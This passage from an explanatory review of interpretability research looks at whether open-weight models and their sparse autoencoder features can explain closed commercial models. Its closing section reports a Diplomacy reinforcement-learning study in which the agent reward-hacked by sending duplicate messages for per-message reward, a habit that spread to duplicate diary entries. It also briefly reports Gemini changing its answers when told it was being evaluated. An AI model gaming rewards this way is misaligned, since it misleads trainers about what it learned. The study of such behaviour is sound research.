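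Providers also withdraw closed models. OpenAI, for example, set 23 July 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-5.1-chat-latest and 10 August for the corresponding versions of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3. Once a closed model is withdrawn, nobody can rerun an experiment on it, whereas anyone who has saved a copy of an open model can repeat the work years later. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that auditors should monitor a deployed system continuously, rather than test it once, and estimate the risk that it has stopped meeting a stated requirement. On that view, auditors should report a measured concept effect with a date and a margin of error, and expect to measure it again.

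Finally, researchers need to consider what a provider allows. Ordinary prompts with one concept changed look like normal use, but attempts to reconstruct part of a model don't, and terms of use may forbid them. Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's approval before extracting anything from its models and deleted the data afterwards. They chose their five targets because those were the only production models they could get permission to target in advance.

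## Can an open model stand in for a closed one?

Researchers who can't read a closed model's activations can study an open-weight model as a surrogate and argue that their findings hold for both. Much academic interpretability research relies on surrogates implicitly, because it examines small open models in the hope of learning about large commercial ones.

It is reasonable to hope that an open model can stand in for a closed one, because companies build their models in much the same way. Nearly all of them train transformers on large collections of text that probably overlap. If architecture and training data largely determine which concepts a model learns, a feature in Alibaba's Qwen may have a counterpart in OpenAI's GPT-4o. But two models can be alike in some ways and very different in others, and an explanation of one applies to the other only if they are alike in the ways that the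 explanation depends on.

### Do models converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained on different data and for different purposes. They reason that each additional task rules out some representations, so few would work for a network that does many tasks well. Larger networks are also more likely to reach the best representation.

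To test this, they compared which inputs different networks treat as similar. For every input, they used each network's activations to find its $k$ nearest neighbours among the other inputs, then calculated the share of neighbours that two networks had in common. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks had more neighbours in common. Language models that were better at predicting text also had more neighbours in common with vision models, when the vision models processed Wikipedia images and the language models processed their captions.

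Some of the wider evidence for convergence may come from how researchers measure similarity. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that many similarity scores rise with the number of dimensions, even for unrelated networks. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 32-layer models allow 1,024 comparisons and two 80-layer models allow 6,400, so deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the input pairs and measuring how high the scores went by chance. After the correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared for measures that compare whole representations, but agreement about which inputs are close neighbours remained.

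In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that correcting the best match over layers can itself remove the trend, so they consider global convergence an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what models are converging to.

A surrogate needs to do more than agree with the closed model about which texts are similar. Rotating all of a model's activations changes their directions but leaves every input with the same neighbours. A steering direction from one model could therefore have no useful effect in another, even if the two agree perfectly about similarity. To use one model's features in another, researchers need a way to translate between them.

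### Translating features between models

One way to compare two models is to pair up the features of their SAEs. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) ran the same text through two models and paired each feature in one with the feature in the other whose activity was most closely correlated with it. They then tested whether the paired features were arranged similarly in the two feature spaces. For middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the arrangements scored 0.70 on a measure of how well they match after linear transformations, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. A stricter score based on the distances between features was only 0.195, though still far above chance.

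These scores cover a selected minority of features. Lan and colleagues discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spacing, pairs with no top keyword in common, and cases where several features matched the same one, which typically left about 20% of the pairs. Some groups of concepts matched better than others. Features for emotions scored 0.83 in two small Pythia models, compared with 0.15 for random pairings within the group, but features for countries in two Gemma models did not clearly beat chance.

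A second approach skips the pairing and learns a map between the activations themselves. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, ran text through a small model $A$ and a larger model $B$ from the same family, and fitted one linear map in each direction:

$$h_B \approx P_{\uparrow}h_A + b_{\uparrow}, \qquad h_A \approx P_{\downarrow}h_B + b_{\downarrow}$$

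These maps turn an SAE for $A$ into an SAE for $B$. $P_{\downarrow}$ maps an activation from $B$ to $A$'s space, the SAE reconstructs it, and $P_{\uparrow}$ maps the reconstruction back to $B$'s space. Because the maps are linear apart from their offsets, the combination is itself an SAE with encoder weights $W_{enc}P_{\downarrow}$ and decoder weights $P_{\uparrow}W_{dec}$.

The transferred SAE was a poor dictionary but a good starting point for further training. An SAE moved from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B left about 42% of the variation in the larger model's activations unexplained. This is partly because the smaller model's activations have 2,304 dimensions and the larger model's have 3,584, and the transferred SAE can't detect anything in the extra dimensions. In a pair of Pythia models, continuing to train a transferred SAE took 30% to 50% less computation than training a new one to the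 same high accuracy.

Single directions were easier to transfer. Probes trained on the smaller Pythia model worked nearly as well on the larger one as probes trained on the larger model itself. A steering vector for changing the language of a reply transferred well between the Gemma models for some languages and badly for others. Chen and colleagues also found that features for sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while features for meaning tended to transfer either well or hardly at all. This complicates safety research, which mostly concerns meanings such as deception, because checking whether a given feature transfers requires activations from both models.

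*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) describes a method that fits the map to the two models' output matrices instead of their activations. Each output matrix holds the list $u_t$ for every token. The method then uses the map to move steering vectors between different sizes of Llama 3 or of GPT-2. Most transferred vectors had similar effects to the originals. But a closed model's output matrix is private, and even someone who had it could not insert a steering vector into the model.

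An open model can stand in most easily for a closed one that is a lightly modified version of it. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half of the weights in the main layers of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, and found that SAEs trained on the original models worked only slightly worse on the reduced ones than new SAEs did. An open model's SAEs might therefore help interpret a commercial product built on that model, but only for someone who can read the product's activations.

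| Method | What it needs from the second model |
|---|---|
| Comparing nearest neighbours | Activations |
| Pairing SAE features | Activations, an SAE and the same tokenizer |
| Fitting a map between activations | Activations |
| Fitting a map between output matrices | The output matrix, and write access for steering |
| Reusing an SAE on a modified copy | Activations |

None of these methods can be applied to a closed model. They have also mostly been tried on closely related models, such as two sizes of Gemma, which share a tokenizer and much of their training. Success on such pairs is encouraging, but Qwen and GPT-4o are less alike.

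### Different dictionaries for the same model

Even if the surrogate and the closed model were identical, two SAEs trained on them could learn different dictionaries of features, because each SAE starts training from different random weights.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs trained on the same activations in the same order, with only the random seed changed. Paulo and Belrose matched the features of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if its encoder directions and its decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared between SAEs with about 33,000 features each on Pythia-160M, and 30% between SAEs with 131,000 features each on Llama 3 8B. When they compared nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one SAE appeared in none of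 the others.

Many of the unshared features had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other dictionary responded to fragments of longer words. An investigator who found the citation feature in a surrogate might conclude that the model has a special concept for such citations, but someone who repeated the training might never find that feature.

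Later work suggests that the features that matter most are more stable. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that an average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the dictionaries were smaller and the test compared only decoder directions. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing unstable ones, which were more often about spelling, capitals or punctuation. The unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, but each SAE divided that region differently.

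A feature in one sparse autoencoder (SAE) may correspond to a combination of features in another. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) tested this with attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another and the output. Translating each feature of one SAE into a single feature of another, trained with a different seed, gave a score of 0.22 for rebuilding the graph. Allowing combinations of up to 32 features raised the score to 0.57.

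Researchers therefore can't conclude much from whether two models share a single feature. A direction or group of features that reappears across random seeds is a better candidate for comparison, but they still need a way to compare it with a model whose activations they can't see.

### Measuring fidelity through an API

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski and colleagues at Meta proposed measuring how well a surrogate matches its target at several levels, and using only log-probabilities where possible. Their starting point is a consequence that a good linear map would have for outputs. Let $z_S$ and $z_T$ be the last-layer activations of the surrogate and the target, and let $v_S$ and $v_T$ be their answer directions, so that each model's log-odds are $\ell = z \cdot v$. Suppose that a matrix $A$ translates the activations, so that $z_T = Az_S$, and also matches the answer directions up to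 a constant, so that $A^\top v_T = c\,v_S$. Then

$$\ell_T = z_T \cdot v_T = z_S \cdot (A^\top v_T) = c\,\ell_S$$

The two models' log-odds would be proportional, and so would their attributions, the changes $\Delta\ell$ when a researcher deletes part of the prompt. Nobody outside OpenAI can fit $A$ for GPT-4o, but anyone with log-probabilities can check whether the log-odds are proportional. If they are far from proportional, no good map of this kind exists, although the models may still be similar in looser ways.

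Chlenski and colleagues measure agreement with $r^2$, the squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in one model's values that a straight-line function of the other's accounts for. It is not affected by differences in scale, which are large. GPT-4.1's log-odds go beyond ±30, while Llama 3.1-8B's stay within ±10.

The researchers compared eleven models from four families. They ran five on their own hardware, with full access to activations: four sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1-8B. They used the other six through APIs, but three of those were larger Llama models, whose weights are public. Only GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite were closed.

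The main test was BoolQ, a set of short passages, each with a true-or-false question. Chlenski and colleagues deleted one segment at a time, usually a sentence, a method they call leave-one-out ablation. They later repeated the ablation with 10,000 single-word deletions. The table gives the median $r^2$ over pairs of models.

| What the measure compares | Formula | Sentences | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
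| Predictions | $r^2(\ell_S, \ell_T)$ | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| Attributions | $r^2(\Delta\ell_S, \Delta\ell_T)$ | 0.451 | 0.168 |
| Size of the internal response | $r^2(\lVert\Delta z_S\rVert, \lVert\Delta z_T\rVert)$ | 0.843 | 0.538 |
| Direction of the internal response | $r^2(\gamma_S, \gamma_T)$ | 0.201 | 0.019 |
| Attention | $r^2(\alpha_S, \alpha_T)$ | 0.904 | 0.801 |
| Surrogate's attention with target's attributions | $r^2(\alpha_S, \Delta\ell_T)$ | 0.002 | 0.002 |

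The first two rows, prediction fidelity and attribution fidelity, cover all 55 pairs. The next three are forms of mechanistic fidelity and cover only the ten pairs of open models, because they require activations or attention weights from both models. The last row, cross-level fidelity, tests whether something inside the surrogate predicts the target's behaviour, so the target can be closed.

Two models can give the same answer while relying on different parts of the input. Suppose both give log-odds of 2 for "true" after reading a passage with two relevant sentences. Deleting the first sentence lowers the first model's log-odds to 0.5 and leaves the second model's unchanged. Deleting the second sentence instead lowers only the second model's log-odds, also to 0.5. An explanation of one model's answer would therefore be wrong about the other's.

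The closest pair was Llama 3.1-70B and Llama 3.3-70B, with agreement of 0.956 for predictions and 0.826 for attributions. For the 30 pairs of a model with readable activations and one behind an API, the median for attributions was 0.404. Across all the benchmarks, predictions agreed more than attributions in 360 of 385 comparisons. Both were low on WinoGrande, where a model chooses the right word to fill a blank, with medians of 0.224 for predictions and 0.152 for attributions.

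Attribution fidelity also depends on what the researcher changes. In a test of whether one statement follows from another, Chlenski and colleagues replaced the system prompt, the general instructions that come before the user's question, with each of ten alternatives. The average $r^2$ for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 was 0.840 for predictions but 0.095 for the shifts in log-odds that the new instructions caused. An investigator who wants to know how a closed model responds to instructions can't rely on a surrogate just because it passed a test with deleted sentences.

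### Similar size, different direction

Writing an attribution as a product separates the size of the change in the activation, $\Delta z$, from its direction:

$$\Delta\ell = \lVert\Delta z\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert\,\gamma, \qquad \gamma = \cos(\Delta z, v)$$

The length $\lVert v\rVert$ is the same for every deletion, so only the other two factors vary. If $v$ has length 1, the activation moves by 10 units, and the cosine is 0.1, the log-odds change by 1. With a cosine of −0.1, they change by −1. In the models Chlenski and colleagues studied, most cosines were close to zero (the largest were about 0.4), so a small difference in angle could change the sign of an attribution.

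Open models mostly agreed on how far a deletion moves the activation (0.843) but much less on the direction (0.201). Some of the agreement on size is trivial, because deleting part of the instructions moves every model's activation a long way, whatever the passage is about. When the researchers shuffled the sizes among segments with the same role and position in the prompt, an $r^2$ of 0.681 remained. For sentences in the passage alone, agreement on size was lower (0.599), but shuffling left almost nothing, so role and position explain little of it. The low agreement on direction does not set an upper limit on attribution fidelity, because the same open models had a median of 0.394 for attributions on those sentences and only 0.137 for direction.

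Attention is the most misleading of the internal measures. Attention weights determine how much each token draws on earlier tokens in a layer, and researchers have often treated them as a sign of which tokens are important to a model's output. The open models' attention weights, averaged over all layers, were very similar to one another, but they predicted almost nothing about whether a segment pushed another model towards "true" or "false". They predicted the size of the effect somewhat, with an $r^2$ of about 0.20 over all segments and 0.14 within passages. The distance a sentence moves the surrogate's activation better predicted the size of its effect on another model, with an $r^2$ of 0.425 within passages.

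Chlenski and colleagues call this pattern an access-validity inversion. The internal signals that agree best across models are poor evidence about causes, but any customer with access to log-probabilities can measure causes directly by deleting text and observing how the output changes. The researchers suggest that training forces models to agree on the directions that determine likely outputs and lets them differ elsewhere.

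### How much of the agreement is real?

Predictions correlate more strongly between models than attributions do, partly because BoolQ answers are either "true" or "false". Reasonably accurate models give positive log-odds when the answer is "true" and negative log-odds when it is "false". Plotting one model's log-odds against another's therefore gives two clusters, and the distance between them produces a high correlation even if the models' log-odds are only weakly correlated within each cluster. An attribution is the difference between two log-odds for the same question, so the subtraction mostly removes this effect.

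| Prompts | Predictions | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The gap nearly closes among prompts with the same correct answer, and it reverses when both models also answer correctly. The last two rows need some caution, because keeping only correct answers also narrows the range of log-odds, which tends to lower a correlation. But they show that high prediction fidelity mostly reflects agreement on the answer rather than on how strongly the passage supports it. Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a surrogate, because the pairs with high prediction fidelity nearly always had high attribution fidelity too (a rank correlation of 0.94).

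Attribution fidelity also needs a baseline, so Chlenski and colleagues shuffled a model's attributions among segments with the same role and position, in prompts with the same correct answer and the same answers from both models. The median $r^2$ after shuffling was 0.175, so two models can agree that much without responding to a segment's content. Nearly all of this agreement came from deleting the question, which moves any model away from the answer it gave. For sentences in the passage, the baseline was only 0.017 and the observed median was 0.404, so most of the agreement there depends on the sentences' content.

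The upper limit comes from randomness in the APIs. If a model's attributions in one run have a correlation of $\rho$ with those in a repeat run, then

$$r^2(\Delta\ell_S, \Delta\ell_T) \le \rho_S\,\rho_T$$

Over five runs, $\rho$ was 0.953 for GPT-4o and 0.958 for GPT-4.1, which gives that pair a ceiling of 0.913, the lowest of any pair. Adjusting every pair for its ceiling raises the median only from 0.451 to 0.455, so noise explains almost none of the disagreement between the models.

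Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave identical outputs in all five repeat runs, but its attributions had a correlation of only 0.925 with those from about two months earlier, presumably because Google had changed something about the service. When GPT-4.1 was nearly certain of an answer, the other answer often fell outside the 19 most likely tokens that the API returned, so a typical comparison with that model was missing about a quarter of the segments.

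### When Qwen explains GPT-4o

A surrogate can work well on some prompts even when its average result is poor. Chlenski and colleagues looked for such prompts using Qwen 2.5-14B as the surrogate and GPT-4o as the target. For each passage, they checked whether the sentence that most affected Qwen's answer also most affected GPT-4o's.

They sorted the prompts by how strongly Qwen's own answer rested on one sentence. If $\Delta\ell_i$ is the attribution of sentence $i$, its support for the answer is

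$$s_i = \Delta\ell_i \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\ell)$$

and the support for the prompt is the largest $s_i$ in the passage. For example, if Qwen's log-odds for "true" are 4 and deleting the second sentence lowers them to 1, that sentence has a support of 3. If Qwen answers "false" with log-odds of −4 and a deletion raises them to −1, the support is again 3. Calculating it requires nothing from GPT-4o.

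Qwen's choice of the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o was correct 82% of the time on the third of prompts with the highest support, and 47% of the time on the rest. On the high-support prompts, choosing a sentence at random would succeed 29% of the time, while choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question succeeded 63% of the time. Qwen's advantage over this stronger baseline is about 19 percentage points.

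The pattern held for all six models behind APIs. Qwen matched them on 76% to 86% of high-support prompts and 43% to 53% of the others. Llama 3.1-8B, a smaller surrogate from another family, did almost as well. On the prompts where Qwen had high support, a typical pair of the API models agreed with each other 78% of the time, so Qwen matched an API model about as often as another commercial-scale model would have.

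Qwen's confidence could not replace support as a predictor of when it would match the targets. When the researchers sorted prompts by the size of Qwen's log-odds, Qwen matched the targets slightly less often on the most confident third (57%) than on the others (61%). A model can be highly confident in an answer without depending on any one sentence, for instance because several sentences contain the same information.

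Even the high-support result holds mainly for prompts that the surrogate, Qwen, answered "true", which made up more than four in five of the high-support prompts. On those it answered "false", the match fell to between 53% and 68%, depending on the target. A true statement usually has one sentence in the passage that confirms it, but a statement may be false because of something the passage doesn't mention, and deleting text can't reveal that.

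Qwen was also a poor stand-in when a target made a mistake that Qwen didn't. On high-support prompts, their top sentences matched 66% to 80% of the time when both gave the same wrong answer, but only 40% to 49% of the time when the target was wrong and Qwen was right, which was no better than on low-support prompts. Auditors often want to explain this kind of failure, where a commercial model does something that other models don't.

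### What a surrogate claim has to show

Chlenski and colleagues tested which parts of a prompt matter in classification tasks. They did not test SAE features, probes or steering vectors, and they suspect that differences between SAE seeds would make feature-level fidelity low as well. Nobody has yet shown that a feature in an open model predicts a closed model's behavior better than the surrogate's plain attributions. The closed models in the study are also now old, and open-ended writing and agents' actions have no fixed pair of answers from which to calculate log-odds.

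Repeating the study on the newest models would be expensive. Without log-probabilities, 100 sampled answers for each of the 27,516 BoolQ deletions would come to about 2.75 million answers per model.

A smaller test could still support a specific claim. Suppose an investigator finds a feature in Qwen for legal disclaimers, shows that suppressing it makes Qwen more willing to give medical advice, and suspects that the same concept affects GPT-4o. The investigator should first check that the feature, or a group of features with the same effect, reappears in SAEs trained with other seeds, then add and remove disclaimers in a set of prompts and run both models on them. Across prompts, the effects on GPT-4o should match Qwen's more closely than a word-matching rule or shuffled data would, and they should be larger than GPT-4o's own variation between runs. If the claim is about a particular failure,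 the set must include prompts that cause it in GPT-4o, and Qwen must show the failure too.

By the end of this test, the investigator has measured GPT-4o's response to disclaimers directly and no longer needs Qwen to predict it. Qwen was useful as a source of the hypothesis, because its activations pointed to a concept that might not have occurred to anyone reading the prompts. Testing that one concept on a closed model takes far fewer queries than testing every possible concept. A surrogate could also save queries if its support scores reliably identified the prompts on which its explanations carry over, as they did on BoolQ.

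A successful test would show that disclaimers affect both models' answers in similar ways, but not that GPT-4o has a disclaimer feature or that suppressing one would change its advice, since many different internal mechanisms could produce the same responses. Testing those two claims requires reading and changing GPT-4o's activations, which only OpenAI can do.

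## What do another model's features reveal about a closed model's text?

Researchers can collect a closed model's replies, run them through an open-weight model that already has an SAE, and use the active features as tags, such as "offers further help" or "Markdown table". The open model serves as a reader model. It doesn't have to compute its own answers the way the closed model does, so the method doesn't depend on surrogate fidelity. The reader model only needs features that respond to the properties of text that the researchers care about.

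### Tagging text with a reader model

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used this method to compare ten models. Five were closed: xAI's Grok-4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers sent the same 1,000 chat prompts to every model and ran the replies through Llama 3.3 70B. A 65,536-feature SAE from the interpretability company Goodfire then encoded Llama's activations at layer 50.

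The SAE produces a separate list of feature activations for every token. To get one list per reply, Jiang and colleagues kept each feature's highest activation on any token, which is known as max-pooling. If $z_{t,i}$ is the activation of feature $i$ on token $t$, the reply's score for that feature is

$$v_i = \max_t z_{t,i}$$

A reply has the feature if $v_i$ is above zero. Let $f_i(M)$ be the share of model $M$'s replies that have feature $i$. To find what sets a target model $T$ apart, the researchers looked for features with a large value of

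$$D_i = f_i(T) - \max_{M \neq T} f_i(M)$$

Suppose a feature is active in 400 of the target's 1,000 replies, 250 of a second model's and 150 of a third's. Then $D_i$ is 0.40 − 0.25, or 0.15. Because $D_i$ subtracts the highest of the other frequencies rather than their average, it is positive only if the feature is active more often in the target's replies than in any other model's.

Many of the SAE's existing labels were wrong or too vague, so a language model wrote new ones for the 200 features with the largest differences. A further prompt merged overlapping labels into at most ten hypotheses. A language model judge then checked every reply for each hypothesised property, without using the features. Jiang and colleagues counted a hypothesis as valid if the judge found the property more often in the target's replies, by over one percentage point. They ran the judge on the same replies that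 had suggested the hypotheses, which is a weaker test than using new text.

The scores depend only on the text and on Llama, the model reading it. If a person typed out one of Grok-4's replies word for word, Llama would give it the same scores. The features therefore describe the text as Llama represents it, not the computation in Grok-4 that produced it. An active hedging feature is evidence that the reply hedges, but not that Grok-4 has a hedging feature or was uncertain. Steering with the feature would change only Llama's behaviour.

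### Finding concepts nobody listed in advance

A language model could also read the replies directly and list the differences, so using an SAE needs some justification. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones. They review an evaluation with 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, in which classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than classifiers trained on the activations. But the concepts in those tasks were chosen in advance, and an investigator comparing a new model with the last one may not know what to look for.

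Much of the evidence for this view comes from an earlier experiment by the same research group. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that predict an outcome, such as which of two headlines gets more clicks. They trained their SAE on embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small instead of an open reader's activations. That model is closed, but its API returns all 1,536 numbers of each embedding, which are enough to train an SAE. The researchers then fitted a regression that set most features' weights to zero, leaving 20 predictive ones, which GPT-4o labeled.

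A feature may predict the outcome well while its label doesn't, and Movva and colleagues proved a limit on how much the label can lose. Let $Z$ be 1 if the feature is active on a text and 0 if not, let $\hat{Z}$ be 1 if the text contains the concept in the label, and let $Y$ be the outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1. The separation of the feature is the difference it makes to the average outcome:

$$S(Z) = \big|\,E[Y \mid Z=1] - E[Y \mid Z=0]\,\big|$$

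The label's separation $S(\hat{Z})$ has the same form, and

$$S(\hat{Z}) \ge S(Z) - \delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1 - \min(\text{recall}, \text{precision})}{\min(\Pr[\hat{Z}=0], \Pr[Z=0])}$$

Precision is the share of concept-containing texts that activate the feature, and recall is the share of feature-activating texts that contain the concept. Suppose headlines with the feature win 60% of the time and others win 45%, so $S(Z)$ is 0.15. If precision and recall are both 0.95, and the feature and the concept are each present in 10% of headlines, $\delta$ is about 0.06 and the label's separation must be at least 0.09. With precision and recall of 0.80, $\delta$ is 0.22, which is larger than $S(Z)$, so the bound no longer guarantees any separation.

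Movva and colleagues generated 20 hypotheses for each of three datasets: headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. They tested the hypotheses on held-out texts. The table compares their method with two that rely heavily on language models (NLParam and HypoGeniC) and one that groups texts by topic (BERTopic). The costs and times are for the speeches only.

| Method | Significant hypotheses, out of 60 | Cost | Minutes |
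|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 45 | $1.29 | 18 |
| NLParam | 24 | $69.92 | 905 |
| BERTopic | 23 | $0.19 | 3 |
| HypoGeniC | 20 | $11.02 | 575 |

The SAE method also used all 114,000 training speeches, whereas NLParam and HypoGeniC used only 20,000 to limit costs. HypoGeniC predicted restaurant ratings slightly better than the SAE method, but partly by using hypotheses that nearly restate the rating, such as disappointment with the meal. People wrote all of these texts, so the results show that the SAE method works but provide no evidence about closed models. To compare models, researchers could use the method to predict which model wrote each text.

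Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach to detect machine-written text in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained a classifier on text from people and from 41 language models, using features from published SAEs for Google's small Gemma-2-2B. On a test set unlike the training data, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.856 for a copy of Gemma that they fine-tuned as a detector. When they kept only features whose labels accurately predicted their activity, the SAE classifier's AUROC fell to 0.882, so some of what distinguishes machine text is in features that nobody has described well. SAE features separated GPT-4o's peer reviews from human ones almost perfectly, but so did a classifier based on grammar and punctuation, which shows that some comparisons don't need SAEs.

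### Differences between commercial models

In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, Grok-4 stood out for inviting further conversation. The judge found polite offers of more help in its replies 46 percentage points more often than in those of GPT-5, the next highest. One prompt was a riddle that described eggs in a carton and then asked how many had left the basket. Grok-4 pointed out that the description never mentioned a basket, answered under several interpretations and asked for more context. Gemini 2.5 Pro stood out most for opening with phrases such as "Of course!", which it did 51 points more often than the next-highest model.

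The researchers also compared five generations of OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5. Each generation mentioned trade-offs more often than the last, and personalised offers to follow up began with GPT-4.1. Newer models also appeared more likely to personify objects during role-play. When the researchers tested this with 185 new role-play prompts, GPT-5 did it nearly every time.

Another of their comparisons shows why a difference needs a control. Telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being evaluated made its answers to coding problems 22 points more likely to contain structured, step-by-step analysis. Telling it that it was deployed in production produced an 18-point increase, so the change may have had little to do with evaluation.

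Jiang and colleagues compared the SAE with two baselines in which a language model listed differences between replies to the same prompt, then summarised or clustered them. The differences found with the SAE were larger on average, but the clustering baseline also found Grok-4's offers of further help, with a gap of 46.1 points compared with 46.3 for the SAE. On film descriptions with known genres, GPT-5, asked directly for the main difference, scored 0.90 for similarity to the right answer, while the SAE scored 0.75.

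The SAE's clearest advantage was that it used fewer tokens. It took 3.5 million tokens to compare the ten models, while the baselines took 25.3 million and 27.5 million. Most of the saving comes from tagging each model's replies only once, whereas the baselines process them again for every comparison. With only two models to compare, the SAE used 0.7 million tokens and the baselines used 1.7 million and 1.3 million.

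A better baseline removed much of the SAE's advantage in quality. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, improved the clustering method, adapted the SAE method, and tested both on replies to 500 new prompts. They measured how often a hypothesis applied to a pair of replies and, when it did, how often it identified the right model. The two methods performed about equally well on both measures.

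However, the two methods produced different kinds of hypotheses. When Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model's hypothesis was that the newer one "uses tables to present organized and structured information". The SAE method found more pipe and hyphen characters, which Markdown uses to draw tables. A direct count confirmed that the share of replies with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. In another test, a version of Qwen fine-tuned on risky financial advice wrote replies averaging 68 tokens instead of 496, and only the language model detected the change. Max-pooling probably hides such a change because it keeps each feature's strongest activation and discards the number of tokens. An investigator comparing two models could reasonably start with a language model and save the SAE for comparisons among many models.

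### Reading an agent's training runs

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to text longer than chat replies, produced by agents playing Full-Press Diplomacy. In this board game, seven players negotiate by message, make alliances and often betray one another. The researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B on the game by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns rewards more likely. They did two training runs, only one of which improved the model's play. Each run had 25 batches of 128 trajectories, for a total of 6,400 across both, but most of the analysis used a sample of 900 from the successful run.

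Qwen3's weights are public, so the researchers could have studied its activations, but they used only its text. They ran the text through Gemma 3 27B with a Gemma Scope 2 SAE of about 262,000 features. A trajectory was about 50,000 tokens long, and Gemma processed it in overlapping windows of 1,024 tokens. A feature could therefore reflect the last few messages, but not a promise the agent had made much earlier in the game.

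A trajectory also contains text that the agent didn't write, including the system prompt, updates on the game and the results of tool calls. Yan and colleagues masked this text and counted feature activations only on the agent's own tokens. Otherwise, a change in the other players' messages could have looked like a change in the agent. The masked text can still affect the counts, because Gemma's activation on one of the agent's tokens depends on the earlier text in the window.

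For each feature, they recorded whether it was active at all in a trajectory, and its maximum, mean and total activation. They then measured how closely each of these values followed the training step, mainly with Spearman correlation, which compares the ranking of trajectories by feature activity with their order in training. About 60% of features became more active over training, so a rise alone was not unusual. Total activation can also rise just because the agent writes more.

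Most of the strongly correlated features were uninformative on their own, so the researchers added a step called Meta-Autointerp. A language model labelled each feature and rated it from 1 to 5 for how much it might reveal about the agent's behaviour. The researchers discarded features rated below 3 and used another prompt to group the rest into Meta-Features, each covering similar behaviour that changed in the same direction. For example, four features became a Meta-Feature for talking like Napoleon, with royal titles and references to empire. Two of these features, for "empire" and "royal titles", rose sharply at step 13.

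For comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised every trajectory and then every batch, and Claude Opus 4.5 proposed hypotheses from the batch summaries. To test hypotheses from all the sources, the researchers gave language-model judges two 250-token passages, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which came later. A hypothesis passed if seeing it made the judges significantly more accurate. Three developers of the Diplomacy environment also rated hypotheses without knowing their source.

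| Source of hypotheses | Passed the judges' test | Rated helpful | Rated clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Features | 26 of 29 | 85% | 83% |
| Single features | 9 of 20 | 63% | 72% |
| Language-model summaries | 3 of 14 | 90% | 86% |

A hypothesis can do well on the judges' test even if the behaviour it describes did not change over training. For a behaviour said to have increased, the researchers took the late passage from places where the feature was active but drew the early passage at random. If the agent had used royal titles in 10% of passages throughout training, a judge told that their use increased would choose the passage with titles and be right about 95% of the time. The test mainly shows that a label describes the passages its feature selects. When the researchers drew both passages at random, hypotheses from features improved accuracy by 7.0 points on average and those from summaries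 by 8.3. The correlations themselves, which keyword counts supported, are better evidence for trends such as the Napoleonic language.

Short passages also put the summaries at a disadvantage, because the summaries tended to describe strategies that unfold over a whole game. For example, one of the hypotheses from the summaries was that the agent increasingly focused on attacking Germany.

### Duplicate diaries and a failed run

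The features led to one finding about reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its trainers didn't intend. The agent received 0.02 points for each message it sent while players were moving, and one feature showed that it had started sending duplicates. Another showed that it had started writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. Both kinds of duplicate became more common late in the successful run, and searches for repeated text confirmed the counts. Yan and colleagues conclude that the rewarded habit of duplicating messages had spread to the diary. This is plausible, but they didn't repeat the training without the message reward to see whether the diary duplicates would disappear.

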